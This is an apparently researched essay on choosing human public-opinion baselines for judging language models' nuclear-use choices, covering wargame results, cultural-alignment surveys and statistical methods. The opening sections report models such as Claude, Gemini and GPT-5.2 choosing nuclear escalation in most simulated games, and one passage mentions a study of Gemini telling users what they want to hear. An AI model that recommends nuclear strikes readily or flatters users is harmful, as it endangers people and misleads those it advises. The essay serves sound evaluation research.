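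The rules also encouraged escalation. Whichever side escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Threats to destroy cities brought little territory until someone had used a nuclear weapon. Some scenario texts also encouraged escalation. In one, both players read that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that success required "decisive nuclear action". The Iran survey also put pressure on respondents, with 20,000 soldiers at risk in its scenario, but nobody scored their answers.

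Some of the escalation was accidental. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, even a warning, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the simulation would replace it with an action one to three steps more severe. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that these accidents only made actions more severe. Its title refers to the three times a player reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident after choosing something less extreme. Payne's table of nuclear use includes those two accidents, so it may also include smaller accidental strikes. The table also counts everything above a certain step on the escalation scale, including two options that only threaten cities. The number of games with deliberate nuclear use may therefore be somewhat lower than 20.

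Payne's comparisons between models and between scenarios are more informative than the total. By this count, Claude used nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. GPT-5.2 used them in 17 percent of games with no announced deadline and in 100 percent of games with one. When it played against itself without a deadline, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went beyond a verbal nuclear warning.

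The deadline games also used different stories, including the one about an imminent nuclear attack, so Payne can't attribute the whole change to time pressure.

### One model with three very different rates

All three studies tested GPT-5.2. In Touchent's board game, it launched in at least 93 percent of runs in every language and version. In Payne's simulations, it reached the level of nuclear use in 64 percent of its games. In Jensen and colleagues' scenarios, it threatened nuclear force in 15 percent of its answers and chose nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000.

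The difference in tasks probably explains most of the gap between GPT-5.2's results. In Touchent's game, a model that launched was guaranteed to win and faced no retaliation. In the benchmark, the models recommended a policy to a real country, often against a dangerous enemy, and had no points to win. The two tests also used different model settings and took place months apart. American support for a nuclear strike on Iran ranged from 14 to 56 percent depending on the survey, a narrower range than GPT-5.2's. So using the same scenario matters even more when comparing a model's willingness to use nuclear weapons with a public's than when comparing two publics.

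These rates may not apply to the newer models released since, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of any of the three tests on them. Some tendencies may carry over, since Payne saw strong similarities between how these models played and how their predecessors played in an earlier tournament of simpler games. Jensen and colleagues have published their scenarios and prompts, so other researchers can put the same questions to a newer model or to a sample of people.

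## Whose opinions models trained mostly on English express

Language models learn mostly from English text. Researchers who compare their answers with surveys about religion, family, politics and morality usually find that models answer more like people in Western countries than like anyone else, but the closest country is often not the United States. American surveys may therefore not be the best standard for judging models' nuclear choices.

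### Who writes the English text

In August 2026, 49.5 percent of websites were in English and 6 percent were in Spanish, the second most common language, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*. These figures only roughly indicate what models learn from, because developers choose and filter their text and rarely publish the mix. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, point out that even companies that present themselves as open, such as Meta and DeepSeek, keep their training data secret. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, studied a model made by their own employer, Anthropic, and disclosed only that most of its training text was English.

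The share of English in a model's training data doesn't show the writers' nationality. An Indian newspaper, a Nigerian blog and a Dutch research paper may all be in English. Web addresses don't help much either. In a 2025 crawl by Common Crawl, which archives large parts of the web, 55 percent of pages had addresses with general-purpose endings such as .com, which Common Crawl cannot assign to a region. There seems to be no reliable count of English text by nationality.

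People who write online are also unusual within their own countries. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) cites a United Nations estimate that about 3.6 billion people had no internet access in 2023. An Indian who posts in English has probably had more schooling than the average Indian. So even a model trained on a lot of Indian English might answer differently from the Indians who took part in the Kashmir experiment.

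### Working out a similarity score

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. It compared the probability a model gave to each option with the share of Americans who had chosen it.

Suppose a survey asks whether a nuclear strike would be acceptable in a certain war, and the answers are as follows (the figures are invented):

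| | Acceptable | Mostly acceptable | Mostly unacceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Model | 30% | 30% | 25% | 15% |

Santurkar and colleagues' measure is based on how far one set of answers would have to move along the scale to match the other. To calculate it, add up each row from the left. The public's running totals are 10, 30 and 60 percent, and the model's are 30, 60 and 85. The differences are 20, 30 and 25 points, which add up to 0.75, so the average answer has to move by three-quarters of an option. The largest possible move is three options, from one end of the scale to the other. The similarity score is therefore:

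1 − 0.75 / 3 = 0.75

Sixty percent of the model's answers accept the strike, compared with 30 percent of the public's, which is a larger difference than a score of 0.75 may suggest when a perfect match scores 1. The score also doesn't show the direction of the difference. It would still be 0.75 if the two rows were swapped, although the model would then be the more reluctant one.

Other measures leave out even more. Atari and colleagues correlated a model's answers with a country's average answers across many questions. Haslett and colleagues first rescaled the ratings so that every person and every model had the same average. Both methods show whether a model and a public put things in a similar order, but if a model rated every action two points more acceptable than Americans did, neither would detect the difference. A good match on such a measure therefore can't show that a model's answers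 are as accepting of a nuclear strike as a public's.

### The first comparisons with national surveys

Most of the language models that Santurkar and colleagues tested matched the American public's opinions only about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. All 60 demographic groups in the study were closer to the public as a whole than any of the models was.

To go beyond earlier work that used only American questions and respondents, Durmus and colleagues assembled 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey, a long-running study of beliefs around the world. They measured similarity as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares two sets of percentages without considering the order of the options. Anthropic's model was closest to the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries,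 but its answer to a particular question could still be far from those of all these countries. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35 percent, while 41 percent of Americans and 83 percent of Russians chose the economy.

Atari and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT questions from the World Values Survey, 1,000 times each, and compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 countries. GPT's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and least similar to those of people in countries such as Ethiopia and Pakistan. The similarity was weaker for countries whose culture was less like America's, with a correlation of −0.70 across 49 countries.

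*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023), later extended to newer models, used only ten questions, which researchers use to place countries on a map of values. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from a concern with economic and physical security to "self-expression", which includes tolerance and gender equality. The paper measures similarity by distance on the map. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland, 0.21 from Andorra and 0.45 from the Netherlands, but 4.10 from Jordan. The United States was not among the three nearest countries the paper lists for GPT-4o or for any of the three GPT models before it.

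Uruguay is near the top of one list and Finland is near the top of another, partly because the studies use different questions and measures. In all of the studies, the models' answers lean towards those of people in rich Western countries generally, not just Americans.

### Newer models and Chinese models

More recent studies mostly confirm this lean, even in models made in China. Haslett and colleagues gave ten American and ten Chinese models a moral questionnaire and 19 questions on whether acts such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism can be justified. All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the 19 questions, the Chinese models leaned slightly less towards Americans than the American models did, but this difference was only about a tenth the size of the lean. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek trained its models on the output of GPT models, which could have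 passed on the GPT models' values.

Haslett and colleagues compared the models with only two publics, the American and the Chinese. A model that answered like Finns do would probably also have seemed closer to Americans than to Chinese people.

Studies that use Hofstede's cultural dimensions, six scales for comparing national cultures, disagree about which country Chinese models resemble. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) found DeepSeek's models closer to the United States than to China. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) also found DeepSeek close to American models on some scales, but found that Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, matched Chinese values on all of them. Two of the 20 models that Haslett and colleagues found to resemble the United States were Qwen models. The method seems to affect the result, though the studies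 may also have tested different versions of Qwen.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated Tao and colleagues' test on twelve models from the United States, Europe, China and a Saudi-Chinese project. Two refused too many questions to be placed on the map, and the other ten fell in its self-expression half. Those ten included Qwen models trained on a great deal of Chinese text, so Nguyen and Ahmad doubt that the mix of training text fully explains the Western lean. Their evidence is limited because they asked every question in English, and a Chinese model might answer differently in Chinese.

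In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) questioned GPT-4o-mini in the languages used for each country's survey. The answers varied with the language but still matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries, so asking in the local language doesn't reliably produce local opinions.

### How training on feedback changes the match

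Training a model on ratings of its answers can change whose opinions it expresses. Santurkar and colleagues tested an OpenAI model that had learned only from text and a later one that had also learned from feedback. These are their similarity scores with groups of Americans:

| Group | Text only (davinci) | With feedback (text-davinci-003) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
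| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The text-only model was closest to moderates and people with low incomes, while the later model was closest to liberals and people with high incomes. The later model also resembled every group less than the text-only model did, mainly because it usually gave more than 99 percent probability to a single option. For instance, it approved of President Joe Biden more than 99 percent of the time, a higher rate than even among Democrats.

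The people who give the feedback may help explain this change. OpenAI reported that the workers who gave feedback on an earlier model were mostly young, Southeast Asian or white, and university-educated, with almost nobody over 65. Santurkar and colleagues caution that OpenAI has not revealed who rated the models it sold. Feedback can therefore add the views of people who are neither American nor typical of any country.

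But feedback doesn't always have a large effect. Most of the people who rated answers for Anthropic's model were North Americans, yet Durmus and colleagues found that the amount of feedback training didn't strongly affect whose opinions the model resembled. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), however, cites research that found this later training decisive. Training methods have changed since 2023, so these findings may all be correct for the models studied.

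Training can also make a model resemble Americans even when it isn't imitating them. In the moral questionnaire that Haslett and colleagues used, both Americans and models gave their highest ratings to statements about caring for others and avoiding harm, while Chinese respondents gave these only average ratings. Developers train models to be harmless, which could produce the models' high ratings regardless of who wrote the text they learned from. The same training could make a model more reluctant than Americans to recommend a nuclear strike, even though its survey answers about values resemble theirs.

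### Asking a model to answer as a citizen

A researcher who wants the views of a particular public can tell the model to answer as a member of that public. Tao and colleagues told GPT-4o that it was an average person born and living in a given country. This reduced the average distance between its answers and those of each country from 2.42 to 1.57, and brought its answers closer for 71 percent of countries. The distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but the distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43.

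When asked how people in a particular country would answer, models can exaggerate that country's views by relying on stereotypes. About 31 percent of Russians say that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, roughly the same share as among Americans. The model that Durmus and colleagues tested gave this answer 0.8 percent of the time by default, but 73.9 percent of the time when they asked how a Russian would respond. Only 0.5 percent of its answers as a Russian were that such sex is acceptable, although 42 percent of Russians hold that view. A model might exaggerate Russian support for nuclear strikes in the same way if it relied on the threats made on Russian television.

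A model can also match a country's majority view but leave out the minority. In the 2024 survey, 29 percent of Russians agreed with a limited nuclear strike on Poland. A model that answered "no" every time it was asked to respond as a Russian would match the majority but imply that no Russians agreed. Models can also understate differences between countries. Vicario and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's answers in local languages made many Western and non-Western countries look more alike than they are.

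Language models usually match a country's survey answers more closely when asked to predict how someone from there would answer than when asked to answer as if they came from there. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, asked four newer models 101 World Values Survey questions for the United States and 12 other countries, some Western and some not. GPT-5.4's average gap from the survey, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.343 with no country mentioned, 0.313 when it answered as a citizen and 0.270 when it predicted. Gemini and Qwen also did best when predicting, while Claude did about equally well predicting and answering as a citizen.

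Some of the remaining gap was unavoidable because Wedgwood and colleagues compared a model's single answer with a country's range of opinion. If 60 percent of a public says yes, a model that picks the majority answer, "yes," is still 0.40 away.

The models improved most on religion and least on trust in institutions and democracy. They also improved little for Britain, Canada and the United States, and Qwen's predictions for these three countries were worse than its ordinary answers. Wedgwood and colleagues infer that models handle large, familiar contrasts better than small differences between similar countries. The gap between Britons and Americans on nuclear weapons is one of these small differences. Models built for Arabic, Russian and Hindi speakers did no better overall than the best general models.

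The most encouraging result concerns climate change. In a survey of 125 countries, people said whether they would give 1 percent of their household income to fight global warming and guessed how many others in their country would. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) tested how well four models could estimate the average guess in each country. Claude 3.5 Haiku's estimates were off by about 5 percentage points, as accurate as those of a standard statistical model.

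Claude had an advantage, though, because the researchers had told it how many people in each country were actually willing to pay. With only the country's name, its average error was 7.6 points. Someone who asks a model because no nuclear survey exists can't give it such a figure, and an error of 7 or 8 points would be too large to show which of two similar publics is more willing to use nuclear weapons. Gemini's error was about 15 points even with full information, and all four models were less accurate for poorer and less connected countries.

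### Whether the answers are stable enough to compare

All of these comparisons assume that a model answers a question in much the same way however it is presented. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, argue that this often isn't true. They gave five models 180 survey questions, then reversed the order of the options or asked for a number instead of words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. Listing the options in a different order could therefore change which country a model appears closest to.

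Nguyen and Ahmad compared this noise with the differences between models. For each model and question, they added the variation from repeating the question to the variation from rewording the instructions, then divided the total by the spread between the models' average answers. A result above 1 means the noise is larger than the differences a researcher is trying to measure. The result was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42 percent). Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by as much as 2.4 units on the map of values, about the same as GPT-4o's average distance from all the countries in Tao and colleagues' study.

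Researchers can reduce the noise by averaging over several wordings. Tao and colleagues used ten wordings for most of their models, and Santurkar and colleagues found that their results held when they changed the order of the options. The average position of the ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place was only 0.39 units from the average GPT position in the earlier study. The general lean towards Western values therefore seems real, but the nearest country is much less certain.

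People's answers also depend on the wording and order of questions, as they did in the 2024 Iran surveys. That is a fair reply to anyone who expects models to be perfectly consistent, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A survey averages over many different people, whereas averaging a model's answers removes only the effects of the wordings a researcher tried. All of Nguyen and Ahmad's wordings were in English.

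### No comparison yet for nuclear opinion

No published study appears to have compared models' answers with national surveys on the use of nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues' review of earlier research lists none. It describes a wargame between the United States and China in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts, but the game had no nuclear options and did not compare models with a national public.

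*Hidden Topics* (2026) used a list experiment to ask models indirectly about a nuclear first strike. The model gives the number of statements on a list that it agrees with, but not which ones, and some lists include an extra, sensitive statement. If that statement raises the average count from 2.0 to 2.3, for example, the model seems to agree with it about 30 percent of the time. Adding the first-strike statement raised the counts of both Claude Sonnet and Gemini. List experiments were designed for people, so researchers could give the same lists to national samples.

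The values surveys can't fill this gap, because a model that agrees with Finns or Americans about divorce may not agree with them about bombing a city. Khan and colleagues found that a model's similarity to a culture on some issues poorly predicts its similarity on others. In Santurkar and colleagues' study, models that seemed liberal overall expressed conservative views on religion.

The closest evidence from the values surveys concerns political violence. Vicario and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini generally judged such violence more acceptable than the publics did, and that its answers varied more between countries than the publics' own answers. Its answers on abortion, divorce and similar personal matters, by contrast, followed the usual pattern of clustering around Western values.

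## Which public should serve as the baseline

The baseline should be the public whose opinion matters to the claim being made. A model's opinions on religion and family may be closest to those of Finns, but that resemblance is no reason to judge its nuclear choices by what Finns think.

### Americans, and English speakers generally

Researchers have studied American opinion on nuclear strikes far more thoroughly than opinion in any other country. Someone who wants to give a model a dozen versions of one crisis and compare each answer with people's answers will find that most of the human data comes from Americans.

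That is a good reason to use American data, but it doesn't justify calling the result a comparison with "humans". In the 2023 survey of 24 countries, 38 percent of Americans strongly disagreed that using nuclear weapons can be morally justified, compared with 45 percent of all respondents. A model that strongly disagreed 42 percent of the time would look more averse than people if compared only with Americans, and less averse if compared only with all respondents. American figures suit claims about Americans and tests of systems that will advise American officials.

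Pooling all English-speaking publics seems to fit a model that learned mostly from English text, and the scenario doesn't have to be translated. But it is hard to decide which countries to include. Among countries where many people use English, the share who strongly disagreed was 44 percent in Britain, 41 percent in South Africa, 38 percent in the United States, 27 percent in Nigeria and 25 percent in India. Weighted by population, the share for Britain and the United States together is 39 percent. Adding India lowers it to 28 percent, even though most Indians don't speak English.

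English-speaking publics are more useful side by side than pooled, because a model can read exactly the same text as both Americans and Britons.

### The country that uses the model and the country that acts

If a government uses a language model in military planning, the natural baseline is that country's public. Its citizens pay for the model, share responsibility for what it recommends and would probably suffer any retaliation, so they have a strong claim to know whether it recommends nuclear strikes more readily than they would.

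But a national figure can hide deep disagreement, such as the gap between Republicans and Democrats over a nuclear strike on Iran. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, found a similar problem with values in general. They scored how closely the answers of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel matched those of ten models. A person's country explained between 7 and 28 percent of the variation in these scores, depending on the model. Most of the variation was therefore among people in the same country, where better-educated and better-off people tended to match the models more closely. A government that compares its system with "the public" should at least break the figure down by party and education.

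An ordinary chatbot has users everywhere, so it has no single deploying state. Its developer could compare it with each user's own public, but matching each public would make the chatbot more willing to recommend a nuclear strike to Indian users than to Japanese users, which few developers would want to defend. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* raises the same difficulty for values in general. It asks whether models that match less Western publics break more human rights rules, and concludes that developers have to balance cultural diversity against those rights.

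The acting state is the one whose decision the model advises on or makes. It is often also the state that deploys the model, but the two differ when, say, a French ministry asks a model what Pakistan would do in a crisis. The ministry needs a forecast, so the model's answer should be checked against a survey of Pakistanis. Using the acting state's public as the baseline also fits the existing data, because most of the experiments asked people about a strike by their own government. People's judgments of a foreign state's strike partly reflect their opinion of that state.

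The data have large gaps. Researchers have surveyed Russians about a war with NATO and Indians and Pakistanis about Kashmir, but no survey seems to exist for North Korea, the country for which Jensen and colleagues found the highest nuclear-option rate. Asking a model to play North Korean respondents wouldn't fill the gap. According to *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), instructions that make simulated respondents match individual people better can make the overall spread of answers less realistic. The paper also cites a September 2026 Pew Research Center report, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers? Not Really*.

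In Touchent's board game the acting state is fictional, so it has no public at all.

### The world as a whole

The best argument for using a world average in which each person counts equally is that a large nuclear war could cool the whole planet, so people in every country have a stake in whether one starts. Anyone who claims that a model is more warlike than "humans" is implicitly comparing it with such an average.

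India and China, with more than a third of the world's people, would dominate a population-weighted average. Wightman and colleagues chose not to weight their European results by population so that large countries would not dominate them. But if countries count equally, one Slovak counts as much as about 260 Indians. Either choice can be right, depending on whether the question is about the average person or the average country.

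The 45 percent for all 24 countries is a share of respondents, who included 863 Slovaks and 1,419 Indians, so it is neither kind of average. Asking a model to answer as a "typical person" doesn't give a world average either. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) tested this with questions about values and found that the models' answers resembled those of people in Catholic Europe and varied much less than real people's answers do.

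Reporting the full range across countries avoids the problem of weighting, but it is useful mainly for spotting extreme behaviour. The share of people who strongly disagreed that nuclear use can be moral ran from 25 percent in India to 70 percent in Slovakia. A model at 5 percent would be less averse than any of the 24 publics, regardless of which country was chosen as the baseline. But a model could score anywhere from 25 to 70 percent and still be inside the range, and surveying more countries can only widen it.

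### No public at all

Majority support for a nuclear strike doesn't make the strike right. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* attributes part of American support to psychic numbing and similar distortions of judgment. If that is correct, a developer who trained a model to match American opinion would copy errors that many respondents might regret on reflection. The people in the target city would also have no say if they lived outside the country surveyed.

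One alternative is to compare models with what states have done. Payne contrasts his models' readiness to use nuclear weapons with the record since 1945, in which no state has used one in war. But he notes that this record may suffer from survivorship bias, because historians can study only crises that ended without nuclear use. The record therefore can't show how close leaders came to using nuclear weapons, or what they would have done in the harsher crises he simulates.

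Law, ethics and a government's stated policy are better standards than public opinion for deciding what a system should be allowed to recommend, although people dispute what each requires. But they can't show whether a model is more or less willing than people to use nuclear weapons, because that comparison requires a survey of people.

### Whether public opinion matters to those who decide

Presidents, ministers and generals decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, so one could object that none of these publics is relevant. The objection has some force, because officials and the public think differently. *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons* (Logan, 2025) reports matching experiments on the American public and on American military officers and strategists. The officers and strategists were significantly more reluctant to support nuclear use, so a model as willing as the American public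 would be more willing than the professionals it might assist. Members of the public who knew or cared a lot about nuclear weapons answered more like the officers.

But officials do respond to the public. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* describes a 2025 experiment that gave British members of parliament and British and American government employees three scenarios and varied how much the public supported a nuclear strike. In the first scenario, where Iran had carried out a chemical attack, participants who read that the public favoured a nuclear response were significantly more likely to endorse one themselves and to believe that their country would go through with it.

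In the second scenario, retaliation for a North Korean nuclear strike, public support influenced British officials but had no statistically significant effect on American officials or British members of parliament. Perhaps politicians feel less need for the public's permission once the other side has used a nuclear weapon. In the third scenario, a conflict between India and Pakistan, all the groups found India's nuclear threats more believable when the Indian public strongly supported them.

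In the University of Oxford's *Lauren Sukin publishes new article exploring who really shapes nuclear decision making*, Sukin, one of the researchers, concludes that nuclear decisions are not insulated from domestic politics. The evidence supports this for first use, although it comes from two democracies and imagined crises, and most of the participants would have no part in a real launch decision. It is still enough to answer the objection, because public opinion can be worth measuring even if it isn't decisive. The Indian result also supports using the acting state's public as the baseline, since foreign officials considered Indian opinion when judging what India would do.

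For a system that advises a government, the most informative comparison would be with both that country's citizens and its officials. Jensen and colleagues recommend collecting experts' answers to their scenarios, though they expect experts to disagree sharply with one another.

The choice of baseline then follows from the purpose:

| Purpose of the comparison | Baseline | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
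| Test whether a model reacts to the details of a crisis as people do | Americans | Other publics may react differently |
| Rule out translation as the cause of a difference | Americans and Britons, separately | Leaves out most of the world's users of English |
| Judge a government's own advisory system | That government's public and officials | Each group may be deeply divided |
| Forecast what a state's citizens would support | The acting state's public | Some publics have never been surveyed |
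| Make a claim about "humans" | A population-weighted average | India and China dominate it |
| Spot extreme behaviour | The full range across countries | Most results fall inside it |
| Decide what a system may recommend | No public, but law, ethics and stated policy | People dispute what these require |

### An invented model and four publics

Suppose a researcher gives a model the moral question from the 24-country survey 200 times, and it strongly disagrees that nuclear use can be justified in 90 runs, or 45 percent. The standard error measures how much a percentage would typically vary by chance if someone repeated the exercise. For a share p among n independent answers it is:

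√(p × (1 − p) / n)

The model's standard error is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 200), or about 3.5 points. For the 2,011 Americans in the survey, 38 percent of whom strongly disagreed, it is √(0.38 × 0.62 / 2,011), or about 1.1 points. The standard error of the difference is √(3.5² + 1.1²), or about 3.7 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 percent margin of error of about 7.2 points. The 7-point gap between the model and the Americans is just inside that margin, so it could be due to chance.

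| Public | Respondents | Strongly disagree | Standard error | Model minus public | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | 2,011 | 38% | 1.1 points | +7 points | ±7.2 |
| Britons | 1,378 | 44% | 1.3 points | +1 point | ±7.4 |
| Japanese | 1,199 | 57% | 1.4 points | −12 points | ±7.4 |
| Indians | 1,419 | 25% | 1.1 points | +20 points | ±7.3 |

The model is less averse than the Japanese and more averse than Indians, but these runs don't show whether it differs from Americans or Britons. It can't match both, because Americans and Britons differ from each other by 6 points, which is too big a gap to be due to chance in samples this large. If the researcher had done 220 runs and again found 45 percent, the model's gap with Americans would have fallen just outside the margin of error.

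The survey's standard errors are also a minimum, because the formula assumes random samples and these were online quota samples.

Now suppose the researcher wants a single human figure from these four countries. A plain average is (38 + 44 + 57 + 25) / 4 = 41 percent. To weight by population, multiply each share by the country's population in 2023, in millions, and divide by the total:

(343 × 38 + 69 × 44 + 124 × 57 + 1,438 × 25) / 1,974 ≈ 30 percent

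India has nearly three-quarters of the people in the four countries, so weighting by population pulls the average towards India's 25 percent. The model is 4 points from the unweighted average, which is too close to tell them apart, but it is 15 points from the weighted average and clearly more averse. A researcher could therefore use the same runs and surveys to report either that the model is about as averse as people or that it is much more averse.

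### Two hundred runs are not two hundred people

The model's 3.5-point standard error is probably too small, because it is calculated as if the 200 runs were independent answers. Runs of one model on the same prompt are all affected by the same incidental details of its wording, so a second run adds little information to the first.

Survey statisticians have a correction for this, the design effect. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, a test of models' cultural values, apply it to language models. If answers come in groups of n, the design effect is:

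1 + ρ × (n − 1)

Here ρ (rho) measures how alike the answers within a group are. It is 0 when they are no more alike than answers from different groups, and 1 when they are identical. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would give the same precision.

The correction can be large. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of whether Gemini models tell users what they want to hear, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. Responses to the same prompt were correlated (ρ = 0.171), which gave a design effect of 5.15, so the full set carried about as much information as 1,716 independent responses.

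If ρ were also 0.171 for the invented model, the value of its 200 runs would depend on how many wordings of the question the researcher had used:

| How the researcher spent 200 runs | Worth this many independent answers | Standard error | Publics the model differs from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 wordings, once each | 200 | 3.5 points | Japanese and Indians |
| 40 wordings, 5 times each | 119 | 4.6 points | Japanese and Indians |
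| 10 wordings, 20 times each | 47 | 7.3 points | Indians |
| 1 wording, 200 times | 6 | 20.8 points | None of the four |

The last row is strict because a comparison with a public is supposed to be about the opinion rather than the exact sentence used to measure it. Two hundred runs give a precise estimate of how often the model strongly disagrees with that sentence, but they show little about how it would answer the same question worded differently.

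Running the same wording more times adds little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that when a model rated the same item ten times, the ten ratings held only as much information as one to two independent ratings. For the model whose ratings were most alike, going from ten ratings to twenty would raise the equivalent number of independent ratings from 1.116 to 1.123.

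The true ρ for nuclear questions could easily be higher than 0.171, which came from pooling eight versions of Gemini. Jensen and colleagues measured agreement between a model's runs on the same escalation prompt, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and got 0.46 for DeepSeek and 0.78 for Gemini. Those prompts described different crises, so rewordings of a single question would probably give a lower figure. To account for the agreement between runs, Jensen and colleagues used the scenario, not the response, as the unit of analysis. They calculated a rate for each scenario, averaged the rates with equal weight, and estimated the uncertainty by resampling scenarios.

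Removing the randomness from the model's answers doesn't solve the problem either. A setting called the temperature controls how random the answers are. If "strongly disagree" were the invented model's most likely answer, at 45 percent, then setting the temperature to zero would make the model give that answer nearly every time. The results would hide the 55 percent probability of other answers.

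### Counting refusals

Models sometimes decline to answer, and the way a researcher counts these refusals can decide which public the model seems to resemble. Suppose that of the invented model's 200 runs, 90 strongly disagreed, 70 gave one of the other three answers and 40 were refusals:

| Treatment of the 40 refusals | Strongly disagree | Nearest of the four publics |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as not strongly disagreeing | 90 of 200, or 45% | Britons (44%) |
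| Leave them out | 90 of 160, or 56% | Japanese (57%) |
| Count them as strong disagreement | 130 of 200, or 65% | Japanese (57%) |

Leaving refusals out is the fairest match for this survey, because its four published answers add up to 100 percent and so exclude anyone who gave none of them. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) also drops people's "don't know" answers and refusals and rescales the rest, so that people and models choose among the same options.

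A refusal may be the clearest sign of a model's aversion to using nuclear weapons, and leaving it out discards that evidence. Researchers should therefore report the number of refusals and give results both with and without them. A launch rate is meant to show how often the system would recommend a strike. A refusal isn't such a recommendation, so it should count in the total as a run without a launch.

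Refusal rates also vary too much between models to ignore. Wightman and colleagues found rates ranging from under 1 percent for one Mistral model to 21 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. To compare the models on equal terms, they kept only the questions every model had answered. This removed eight questions, most of them about controversial topics or particular institutions. The same rule in a nuclear study could remove the scenarios that matter most.

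A refusal also differs from a failure, such as an answer that breaks off before reaching a decision. Jensen and colleagues counted the two separately. GLM failed to give a valid answer just over 200 times but refused only 5 times, so combining the two counts would have made it look far more reluctant than it was.

### Comparing changes as well as levels

Even a perfectly counted level can match for the wrong reason. Compare the share of Americans who preferred the nuclear strike in Press and colleagues' 2013 experiment with the launch rates of two invented models:

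| Conventional strike's chance of success | Americans | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 20% | 50% | 37% |
| 70% | about 40% | 70% | 37% |
| 45% | about 50% | 80% | 37% |
| Average | about 37% | 67% | 37% |

Model B's average support for using nuclear weapons matches Americans', but its answers don't change with the fact that most affected theirs. Model A's support is 30 points higher than Americans' in every version, but it shifts exactly as theirs does when that fact changes. A general who knew only the averages would wrongly trust Model B to weigh a new crisis as Americans would. The shifts alone wouldn't show how much higher Model A's support is.

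Changes in scores are also more reliable than their levels, for both models and countries. Didenko and colleagues found that varying a model's role, the topic, the language or the temperature could shift its score by more than 20 percent of the scale, but the models' ranking stayed much the same.

But models don't always respond to changed details as people do. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) gave people and eleven open models the same short descriptions of invented individuals, varying their nationality, religion, job and other traits. Germans said they would feel less close to an unemployed person, and most of the models answered similarly, but one Llama model rated the unemployed most favourably. Some models also preferred Syrians to Poles or Ukrainians, the reverse of the Germans' answers.

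Weeber and colleagues think the method works differently on models than on people. A description with many details hides the purpose of the study from people, who then answer more candidly. A model may instead respond to the word "Syrian" with the answer its training favours. If so, the word "nuclear" could have the same effect in a crisis scenario, and a model might avoid the nuclear option in the survey but help to plan a strike when the request uses different words. The eleven models were fairly small, and newer ones may behave differently. Describing the weapon's effects without naming it in some runs would be a worthwhile check.

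Weeber and colleagues also show how to calculate the uncertainty in both the human and the model answers. They grouped the human answers by person because each person rated up to eight descriptions, and grouped each model's answers by description because the model answered every description 200 times.

### What a published comparison should state

*STREAM (ChemBio)* calls for developers to report the number and qualifications of the people in a human baseline, how they were recruited, the conditions they worked under, and any differences between their test and the model's. Developers without a human baseline should explain why and report what they used instead. These reporting standards are also relevant to human baselines for nuclear choices.

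A nuclear comparison should also give the country or countries surveyed, the survey date and, for an average, the weights. It should include the exact question and answer options, and specify whether the question measures preference, approval or a moral view. It should also specify which state would carry out the strike and whether the enemy could retaliate. For the model, it should give the version, language, temperature, and numbers of wordings, runs per wording, refusals and failures. Jensen and colleagues recommend shuffling the order of the options and reporting how often repeated runs agree. The margin of error should account for repeated wordings, and the comparison should vary at least one condition for both the people and the model.

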